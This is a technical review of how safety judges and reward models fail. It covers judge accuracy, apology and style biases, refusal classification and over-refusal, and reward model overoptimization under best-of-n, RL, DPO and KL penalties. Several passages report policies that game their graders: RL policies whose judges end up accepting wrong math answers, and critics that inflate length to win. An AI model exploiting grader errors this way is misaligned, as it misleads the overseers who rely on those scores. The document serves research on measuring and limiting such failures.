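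The study tested the other four judges on a balanced set of 2,746 responses, on which guessing would be right half the time. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy depended on the kind of attack, the topic and the model that wrote the response, and these factors interacted. On plain requests, for example, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Moving the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful didn't help. For one judge, the chance that a harmful response outscored a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

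The errors' dependence on the model matters most in a sweep, because every recipe produces a new model. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model probably differ less in their writing than Llama and Gemma do, so the errors should usually vary less within a sweep.

The design also makes the judges look worse than they would on an ordinary safety test. Most responses to harmful requests are plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and the first judge had screened these out. If nine responses in ten are plain refusals, a judge that grades all of those correctly and 55% of the rest correctly has an overall accuracy of 95.5%. A judge can therefore show high agreement in a published validation while doing little better than chance on the remaining tenth, which is where recipes that have all learned to refuse obvious requests mainly differ.

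The audit's main limit is that it provides little evidence about harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because people never read the responses it had labeled safe. The audit is strong evidence about false alarms, but the smaller test by Eiras and colleagues is more informative about missed harm because humans, rather than another judge, labeled its harmful examples.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also evaluates an attack that generates many responses to a request and keeps the one that such a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. This is best-of-n selection over single responses, so one false alarm is enough for the attack to count as successful on a request.

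### Apologies and polish

A recipe can easily produce a habit that recurs across prompts, and opening with an apology is a likely one. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models that compare two responses and pick the safer one. They first paired each response with a copy that opened with an apology and a statement that the model couldn't respond but was otherwise identical, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, and eight other judges preferred it by margins of 39 to 83 points. Of the remaining two, one was close to neutral and the other, Command R, preferred the original.

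Their other test is closer to choosing between recipes. They took responses from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's responses, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The largest shift was 15 points, and 9 of the 11 judges shifted by more than 2 points. The effect is smaller here because the responses also differ in other ways that can affect the judge's choice.

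The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those that agreed more often weren't reliably less prone to this weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can score well on it by detecting apologies.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar problem in judges of general quality. Four judge models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, gave an overall verdict and separate scores for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over the four judges, the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.999 for style and 0.73 for safety. Each judge gave both the verdict and the separate scores, so its style score may just reflect its overall impression. Another experiment avoided that problem by rewriting a model's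 answers. Making them sarcastic reduced the model's score by 96%, but changing an important fact in each answer reduced it by only 13%.

Feuer and colleagues also compared whole training recipes. They took three models trained on different instruction datasets and tested each before and after a round of DPO. The judge's scores rose from 4.3 to 12.4, from 9.2 to 13.8 and from 18.0 to 40.8. Accuracy on safety benchmarks with known answers rose by only 0.4, 0.6 and 5.0 points, and accuracy on world knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The judge was rating general helpfulness, so its scores would not necessarily track safety. But a developer who used them to choose among these six models would have taken the large gains as broad improvement, even though world knowledge had declined.

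Some of these biases have faded. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that padding a model's responses without changing their meaning changed the model's win rate by less than 2.5 points. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), whose judges include frontier models released up to April 2026, also found almost no preference for longer answers under its one pairwise rubric. Two judges that companies use in production gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated, but still favored responses based on their position in the pair. Repeating a test can therefore show how noisy a judge is, but not whether it has a consistent bias.

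### The wording of the judge's instructions

Changing the judge's instructions can change how two models compare, even when the judge model and the responses stay the same. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to the same responses from six models. The measured harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Most of the variation came from rephrasing the prompt without changing the task structure or the judge's assigned role.

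Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which wording is most accurate. Most of the disagreement came from one category, requests for copyrighted text, where the harm rate varied by almost 40 points across wordings. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. The results of a sweep that leaves out copyright would probably depend much less on the wording.

The models' ranking was fairly stable across prompts. DeepSeek V3 looked least safe under every prompt, but models with similar harm rates sometimes switched ranks. For example, GLM-5 had a higher harm rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% vs. 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% vs. 16.8%).

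### Refusals that are hard to classify

Refusal classifiers have an easier task than harm judges when a response is a plain refusal or a plain answer, but phrase lists still do badly. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared a phrase list with human labels on 50 responses to harmful instructions. The list correctly classified every response that complied but only 36% of the refusals. A Llama Guard safety model correctly classified 88% of the compliant responses and 84% of the refusals.

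Many responses fall between refusal and compliance. A model may add a warning and then help, or decline the main request and supply some of the background. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treated such partial refusals as a separate class, and automatic labeling found only 41.67% of them. Human annotators agreed on that class only 48.57% of the time, so part of the problem is that people don't share a definition. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) checked WildGuard's refusal labels against three annotators. Most of the disputed responses that WildGuard counted as refusals asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered partial help.

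Teaching a model to hedge makes many of its responses fall between refusal and full compliance. If the classifier counts these as refusals, the recipe looks safer on harmful prompts, even when a hedged answer contains the harmful part. It also looks over-cautious on harmless prompts, even when the user got what they needed.

If a benchmark contains only harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, however accurate the refusal classifier is. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) studied this problem with 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set pose the same kind of task but differ in the biological risk of the target, from benign human proteins to toxins and proteins from dangerous pathogens. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

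Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J to measure how well each model's refusals separate the risk levels. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the risky requests. Nine of the 18 frontier models sometimes hedged and then helped with the riskiest requests, which a count of refusals can't show. All the prompts describe legitimate research, so it is debatable how many of the riskier ones a good model should refuse, but whatever the right number, refusing often is different from refusing selectively. A sweep therefore needs harmless prompts in its score or in a gate, like the over-refusal check in some of the AI agents' searches.

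### Overall agreement and close choices

Developers usually validate a grader by reporting its agreement with reference labels over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this agreement can reveal little about how well the grader chooses among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which many teams would accept. But picking the judge's top-scoring response for each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over picking at random. The judge's pick was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

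Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones. This variation raised the overall correlation but didn't help the judge choose among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it tied two-thirds of the pairs it had to separate. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the original four responses.

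The 21% figure applies to choosing among responses, not among recipes. In a sweep, every recipe answers the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty cancel out, and averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the judge's noise. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right measure for ranking whole models.

The effect of easy contrasts does carry over. A grader that correctly separates the original model from a heavily safety-trained one has passed a test like the one with the unhelpful responses. Near the end of a sweep, it has to separate recipes that all refuse most harmful requests and differ by a few points. Zhang's results show the same pattern for whole models. The clearly least safe model keeps its rank, while similar models change order with the wording of the prompt. To learn whether a grader can make the final choice, a developer needs human labels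 on responses from the leading recipes, concentrated on prompts where those recipes get different verdicts.

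## How true quality rises and then falls as a reward model is optimized

A grader's error rates describe its performance on the responses used to measure them. When a developer selects or trains for high scores, the responses change, and the grader may be less accurate on the new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study from OpenAI, first carefully measured how true quality changes as this optimization increases.

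The grader in that study is a *reward model*, a language model with an added output that gives each response a single numerical score. It learns from pairs of responses, with the better one labeled, to give that one the higher score. The researchers optimized a model, called the *policy*, against these scores using reinforcement learning and best-of-n over responses, rather than running a recipe sweep.

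### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve with human judgments would have cost too much, so the study used a synthetic setup. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained earlier on human preferences, replaced the human judges. This "gold" model scored pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, and the higher-scoring response always counted as the better one. The study collected 100,000 such comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gold scores are in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

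One test question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 responses and a sentence about tornadoes as the best of 100. The proxy score of the chosen response rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures the proxies only against the gold model, so it doesn't show how far the gold model departs from human judgment.

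### Two laws and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The study found that the gold score follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how fast they erode. Both must be fitted for each method and each proxy. The researchers found the formulas by trying several forms on the measured curves. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

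For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Replace each response by its rank u among all possible responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is uniform on that scale, and the best of n draws has density n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the best draws. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n, this gives

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

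Each law peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's distance, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

After the peak, reinforcement learning loses its gains more gradually than best-of-n. Best-of-n returns to its starting score at twice the peak distance (four times the KL divergence), while reinforcement learning does so at e times the peak distance (about 7.4 times the KL divergence).

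With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, with a height of 1.25.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

With these values, 16 samples give about four-fifths of the largest possible gain. Going from 64 to 1,400 samples adds little, and going on to 60,000 reverses most of that increase. The proxy score would keep rising throughout, so a developer who saw only that score could not tell that true quality had peaked.

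The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the law accurately predicted the new results.

Under the winner's-curse formula, true quality keeps rising with the proxy score when noise is normally distributed, so such noise can't explain the decline. The study therefore attributes the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when optimization reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

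### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of every size, while β fell as size increased. In the best-of-n law, halving β with α fixed doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start.

More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while using 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Larger proxies improved faster above the threshold but needed nearly as much data to reach it, a result that contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

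Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Because only two sizes were compared, this is weak evidence that a more capable policy is no better at exploiting a reward model.

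Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the divergence without affecting either score. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of which of two methods has optimized harder. The two methods looked much more alike in the study's plot of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

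### Sixty-four recipes and 3.2 nats

The best-of-n formula applies to draws of any kind, so each draw can be a whole training run. Suppose a developer draws 64 recipes independently from some distribution over data mixtures and settings, trains them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the selected recipe's distribution from the original one is at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats.

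The formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Earlier papers had used it as an equality, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the true divergence can be much smaller. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, selection can at most produce the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact only when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. Likewise, when a developer draws from eight equally likely recipes, the divergence can't exceed log 8, or 2.1 nats.

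The bound assumes that the draws are independent. If the developer trains every recipe on a fixed list of 64 and keeps the best, the KL divergence from picking one at random is log 64, or 4.2 nats.

A few nats can still be enough to select a bad recipe. Suppose 1% of the recipes a developer might try exploit a blind spot and outscore all the others. A single random recipe has only a 1% chance of being one of these, but a sweep of 64 has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of including at least one, in which case the developer selects an exploiting recipe.

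The 3.2 nats measure how much selection changes which recipe the developer ends up with. They also don't limit how far the winning model's responses have moved from the original model's, because that distance depends on the training run. One of the 64 recipes might use a high learning rate and end up 50 nats from the original model, and the sweep will still keep it if the grader scores it highest.

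OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Getting that far by choosing among responses would take about 60,000 responses per prompt. A sweep of ten reinforcement learning runs can easily include a model that has gone past 10 nats.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

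Preference methods such as DPO don't use a reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. For each loss they tried seven values of a scale parameter β, which is unrelated to the β in the laws above. A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference model. They measured quality as the share of posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

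As the KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell. The least constrained runs typically did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest ones trained with IPO hardly overoptimized. The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so these data don't favor either law.

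There is no reward model to exploit here, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss compares only responses that appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and two labelers disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss is then lowest whenever the model gives those two equal probability. This is true if each gets 49%, but also if each gets 1% and the third response, which nobody rated, gets 98%.

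These experiments are closer to a recipe sweep than OpenAI's were, because each final point on the curves is a finished model with its own loss function and settings. They also tested two measures that a developer might use to choose among recipes: the training loss, and how often the trained model ranked the preferred response in a pair above the other, based on how its probabilities had changed from the reference model's. Among models of the same size, neither measure had a clear relationship with the win rate. GPT-4, which judged the win rate, has blind spots too, so the true peaks may lie elsewhere, but picking the recipe with the lowest loss would have been a poor way to find the model that wrote the best summaries.

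### How much optimization the data can support

OpenAI's study found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by at most K nats. A given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. They prove that

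gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Both limits hold because the best of m draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log m) above average. A budget of K nats lets a policy choose from roughly e^K candidates. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Whichever number is smaller sets the limit. Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that reaches the bound up to a constant factor.

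The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one produces no further gain. Adding data also becomes a slow way to improve quality. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only 37%.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold model, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest gold score on each curve. A linear fit in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, while a fit in √M explained only 72% to 80% where the proxies had learned from noiseless labels. A fit in log M did almost as well as √(log M), and with the smallest proxy the two were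 statistically indistinguishable, so the slow growth is better established than the square root.

The theorem shows when gains must stop but doesn't predict the fall that follows. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so some of the benefit may come from a greater variety of prompts. The researchers found each peak using the gold score, so a developer who has only the proxy would have to guess where to stop.

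### The accuracy of the judge and the gap to the policy

Many developers now use a prompted judge model as the reward instead of a trained reward model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined. Rewarding correct answers directly raised accuracy to 77%.

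Adding a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided raised peak accuracy to 75%, and accuracy then held up through many more training steps. The critic needed a strict word limit because, in early runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

Kenton and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation is worst when the judge is weaker than the policy, and they found that an even weaker judge failed sooner. But a weaker judge is both less accurate and further behind the policy, so either that gap or the judge's lower accuracy alone could explain the earlier failure.

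Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by testing 12 pairings of policies and judges of different sizes. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on grade-school math with no KL penalty. To measure how deeply a policy exploited its judge, Wang tracked the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, rescaled so that 0 is the judge's initial rate and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. Wang measured judge accuracy by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

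The table shows the seven judges paired with the smaller policy, which answered 33% of new problems correctly before this training.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Depth of exploitation, steps 101–150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
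| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 9% |

By the end, the smallest OLMo judge accepted nearly every solution from a policy that was almost always wrong. Most of the accepted errors were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One solution that the 7B Qwen judge accepted was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

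Across the 12 pairings, more accurate judges were exploited less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Depth correlated more weakly with the gap between judge and policy (−0.30, with an interval that included zero), but with only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally show that judge accuracy is the better predictor. Size alone did not determine how deeply a judge was exploited, since depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

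It is less clear what determines the speed of exploitation. If the gap between judge and policy were what mattered, a judge further ahead of its policy should take at least as long to reach a depth of 0.5. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead reached it in less than a third of the time the other took. Across all 12 pairings, however, neither judge accuracy nor the gap clearly predicted the speed. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study hardly tests the situation that worried Kenton and colleagues.

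Accuracy on new problems also never rose much before it fell. Even at its peak, no pairing gained more than 4 points on average. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller policy made no clear gain under either reward. The early rise in OpenAI's curves is therefore not guaranteed, and a grader can be so poor that optimizing against it never helps.

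### From responses to recipes

The coefficients of the OpenAI laws don't carry over to a sweep, because a sweep chooses once, by average score, rather than separately for each prompt. Suppose that response scores have a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt, and that 64 recipes produce identical models. Choosing the best of 64 responses to each prompt raises the average score by 2.34. Choosing the best of 64 models, each tested on its own sample of 400 prompts, raises the measured average purely by chance, by 2.34/√400, or 0.12.

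A sweep can apply much more optimization pressure when the recipes differ substantially, because some may have passed the peak in true quality during their own training. In the pairings Wang planned to compare, the policies were between 5 and 16 nats from their starting point when exploitation reached a depth of 0.3, compared with 3.2 nats for a 64-recipe sweep. If such runs are among the candidates and the judge used in their training also picks the winner, it will tend to select the runs that most exploited its errors, though a judge with different errors might reject them.

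The closest measurement of how true quality changes as optimization increases comes from a different field. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had AI agents write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA. A quick test on 15 synthetic cases gave the proxy score, and a fuller test on 53 cases with real genomic data stood in for true quality. Smith drew N programs at random from a pool, kept the one with the best proxy score, and looked up its result on the fuller test. In one pool of 114 programs, each written in a single attempt, the winner's score on the fuller test fell as N grew. In a second pool, whose programs came from a different prompt, it rose and then leveled off.

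The two pools gave different results because the program with the highest proxy score in the first pool did badly on the real data and was selected more often as N grew. The second pool contained no such program. One program is little evidence of how common such failures are, but the result shows that selection alone can lower true quality, even if nobody designs the candidates to beat the test. Repeated revision can also do this. In one run where an agent kept improving its program against the quick test, the score on the fuller test rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

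None of these experiments trained a large pool of safety recipes, let a grader choose among more and more of them, and plotted the winner's true quality. One pool of trained models would be enough to draw the whole curve. For responses, OpenAI describes averaging the winner's true quality over every possible subset of n candidates instead of drawing new candidates for each n. In a pool of N, the candidate ranked r-th from the bottom by the proxy wins a fraction C(r − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) of those subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

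These weights also show which recipes need human labels. With 300 recipes, the winner of a random subset of 16 or more comes from the grader's top 60 at least 97% of the time. People would therefore have to judge responses from only those 60 recipes to see whether true quality rises or falls between a sweep of 16 recipes and one of 64.

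## What a KL penalty limits and what it leaves open

Developers who train a model on an imperfect score often add a KL penalty to limit overoptimization. Write r(x, y) for the grader's score of response y to prompt x, π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model. Training then tries to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the penalty coefficient (unrelated to the β in OpenAI's overoptimization laws). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model was trained, and where the quality of the language is known to be reasonable.

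The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, we can solve it for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

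The penalty subtracts β units of score for each nat of divergence from the reference model. If one response scores β higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model by e, about 2.7. If the reference model's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average score rises by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Halving β therefore doubles the gain in score and quadruples the divergence.

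DPO uses the same coefficient, β. Its loss comes from solving the formula for the reward, which gives β log(π*/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. The 0.1 in the sycophancy recipe at the start was such a coefficient.

A KL penalty can fail to work even when a recipe's settings include a coefficient (β) for it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. With a correct implementation, a larger β gave the same training reward at a lower KL divergence. When the penalty's gradient was estimated incorrectly, training enforced no penalty at any value of β. Developers can catch this error by measuring the trained model's KL divergence.

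### The penalty as early stopping

The reinforcement learning curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* came from runs with no KL penalty. In another experiment, the researchers varied the penalty while keeping the policy and proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each.

At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, policies trained with a strong penalty, a weak one or none had about the same gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. This helps if training would otherwise have continued past the peak gold score, but it lowers the final score if the policy settles before reaching that peak.

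At the same divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger. If the same reward model later ranks the finished runs, it would tend to rank a model trained with a penalty above one trained without it when both have the same divergence and true quality.

The researchers saw some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slows the drift from the starting point and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though the researchers could not explain why. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty can fail to improve the trade-off between divergence and true quality, but not that it always fails.

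Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes it as a key part of training on human feedback, but cites 2025 arguments for dropping it to save memory and let the model explore more.

### Grader errors that cost few nats

A KL penalty helps most when the grader is accurate near the reference model and gets worse farther away. It helps much less when the model can exploit a grader error with a small change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that very small, well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

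Safety graders have errors of this kind. Suppose the reference model opens 20% of its responses with an apology, and a judge that scores from 0 to 1 scores those responses 0.5 too high. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an apology by e⁵, or about 148. The share of apologetic responses rises from 20% to 97%, yet the KL divergence from the reference model is only 1.5 nats. If every response opened with an apology, the divergence would still be only log 5, or 1.6 nats.

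The KL penalty depends on how unlikely a response is under the reference model, not on whether the response merits its score. Getting the model to produce gibberish would require a KL divergence of many nats, but changing how often it does something it already does requires only a few.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can guarantee good results. In the paper's model, the score is V + X, where V is true quality and X is the grader's error. Whether the penalty can guarantee good results depends on how often the reference model's responses have very large errors and whether those errors are related to true quality.

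In the favorable case, the tails are light, so large values become rare at least exponentially fast. The optimal policy's weight exp((V + X)/β) factors into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the policy therefore shifts true quality exactly as far as it would with a perfect grader. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that V has no upper bound. Strictly, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, because otherwise Z is infinite for small β and no optimal policy exists. In this case, a weaker penalty never lowers true quality, although it inflates the score more.

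An error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Z is then infinite for every β, and Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies reach an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their true quality is no better than the reference model's.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. A policy raises that chance to 10/t without changing the distribution's shape on either side of t. In each row below, the average error rises by about 15 points. The last column is for the same change to a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, which raises the average by about 10 points.

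| Cutoff t | Responses above t after the change | KL divergence, heavy-tailed error | KL divergence, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 50,000 nats |

With the heavy-tailed error, the policy can get the same gain from rarer and more extreme responses, and the KL divergence this requires approaches zero as the responses become more extreme. With the normal error, extreme responses are too rare for this to work, and raising the average error by 15 points requires a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

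The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow during training. They also note that the problem cannot occur when the score is bounded. Refusal rates, pass rates and ratings from 1 to 10 are all bounded.

Their measurements of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, also mostly pointed to light tails. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They then searched for text that this model scored too highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

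Light tails don't explain why true quality fell in OpenAI's experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that depend on true quality, and they give an example in which this dependence does all the damage. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one point of average quality get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest get no error. The grader is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. But among responses that score above 6, middling ones with a lucky error are more than a million times as common as excellent ones. The average true quality of the selected responses falls from about 0.74 at a cutoff of 1 to 0.32 at a cutoff of 4. At higher cutoffs it rises again but never passes 1, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but with these numbers it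 is 1.)

This resembles safety judging more closely than the heavy-tailed case does, because safety judges' scores are bounded and their errors depend on the kind of response.

### Chi-squared regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and propose one based on the chi-squared divergence. Where KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, the chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself, so training maximizes

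average of r(x, y) − β × average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

In the second row of the table above, the policy makes the extreme responses 10 million times more probable, so they make up 1% of its output. They add 1% of log(10,000,000), or 0.16 nats, to the KL divergence, but they add 1% of 10 million, or 100,000, to the average ratio. In the third row, the KL divergence is even smaller, but the average ratio is ten times larger.

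The ratio also has a direct connection to grader error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(average ratio) × root-mean-square error under π₀

If the average ratio is 4, the average error is at most twice the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. The bound is useful only if this root-mean-square error is finite, which rules out error distributions with the heaviest tails.

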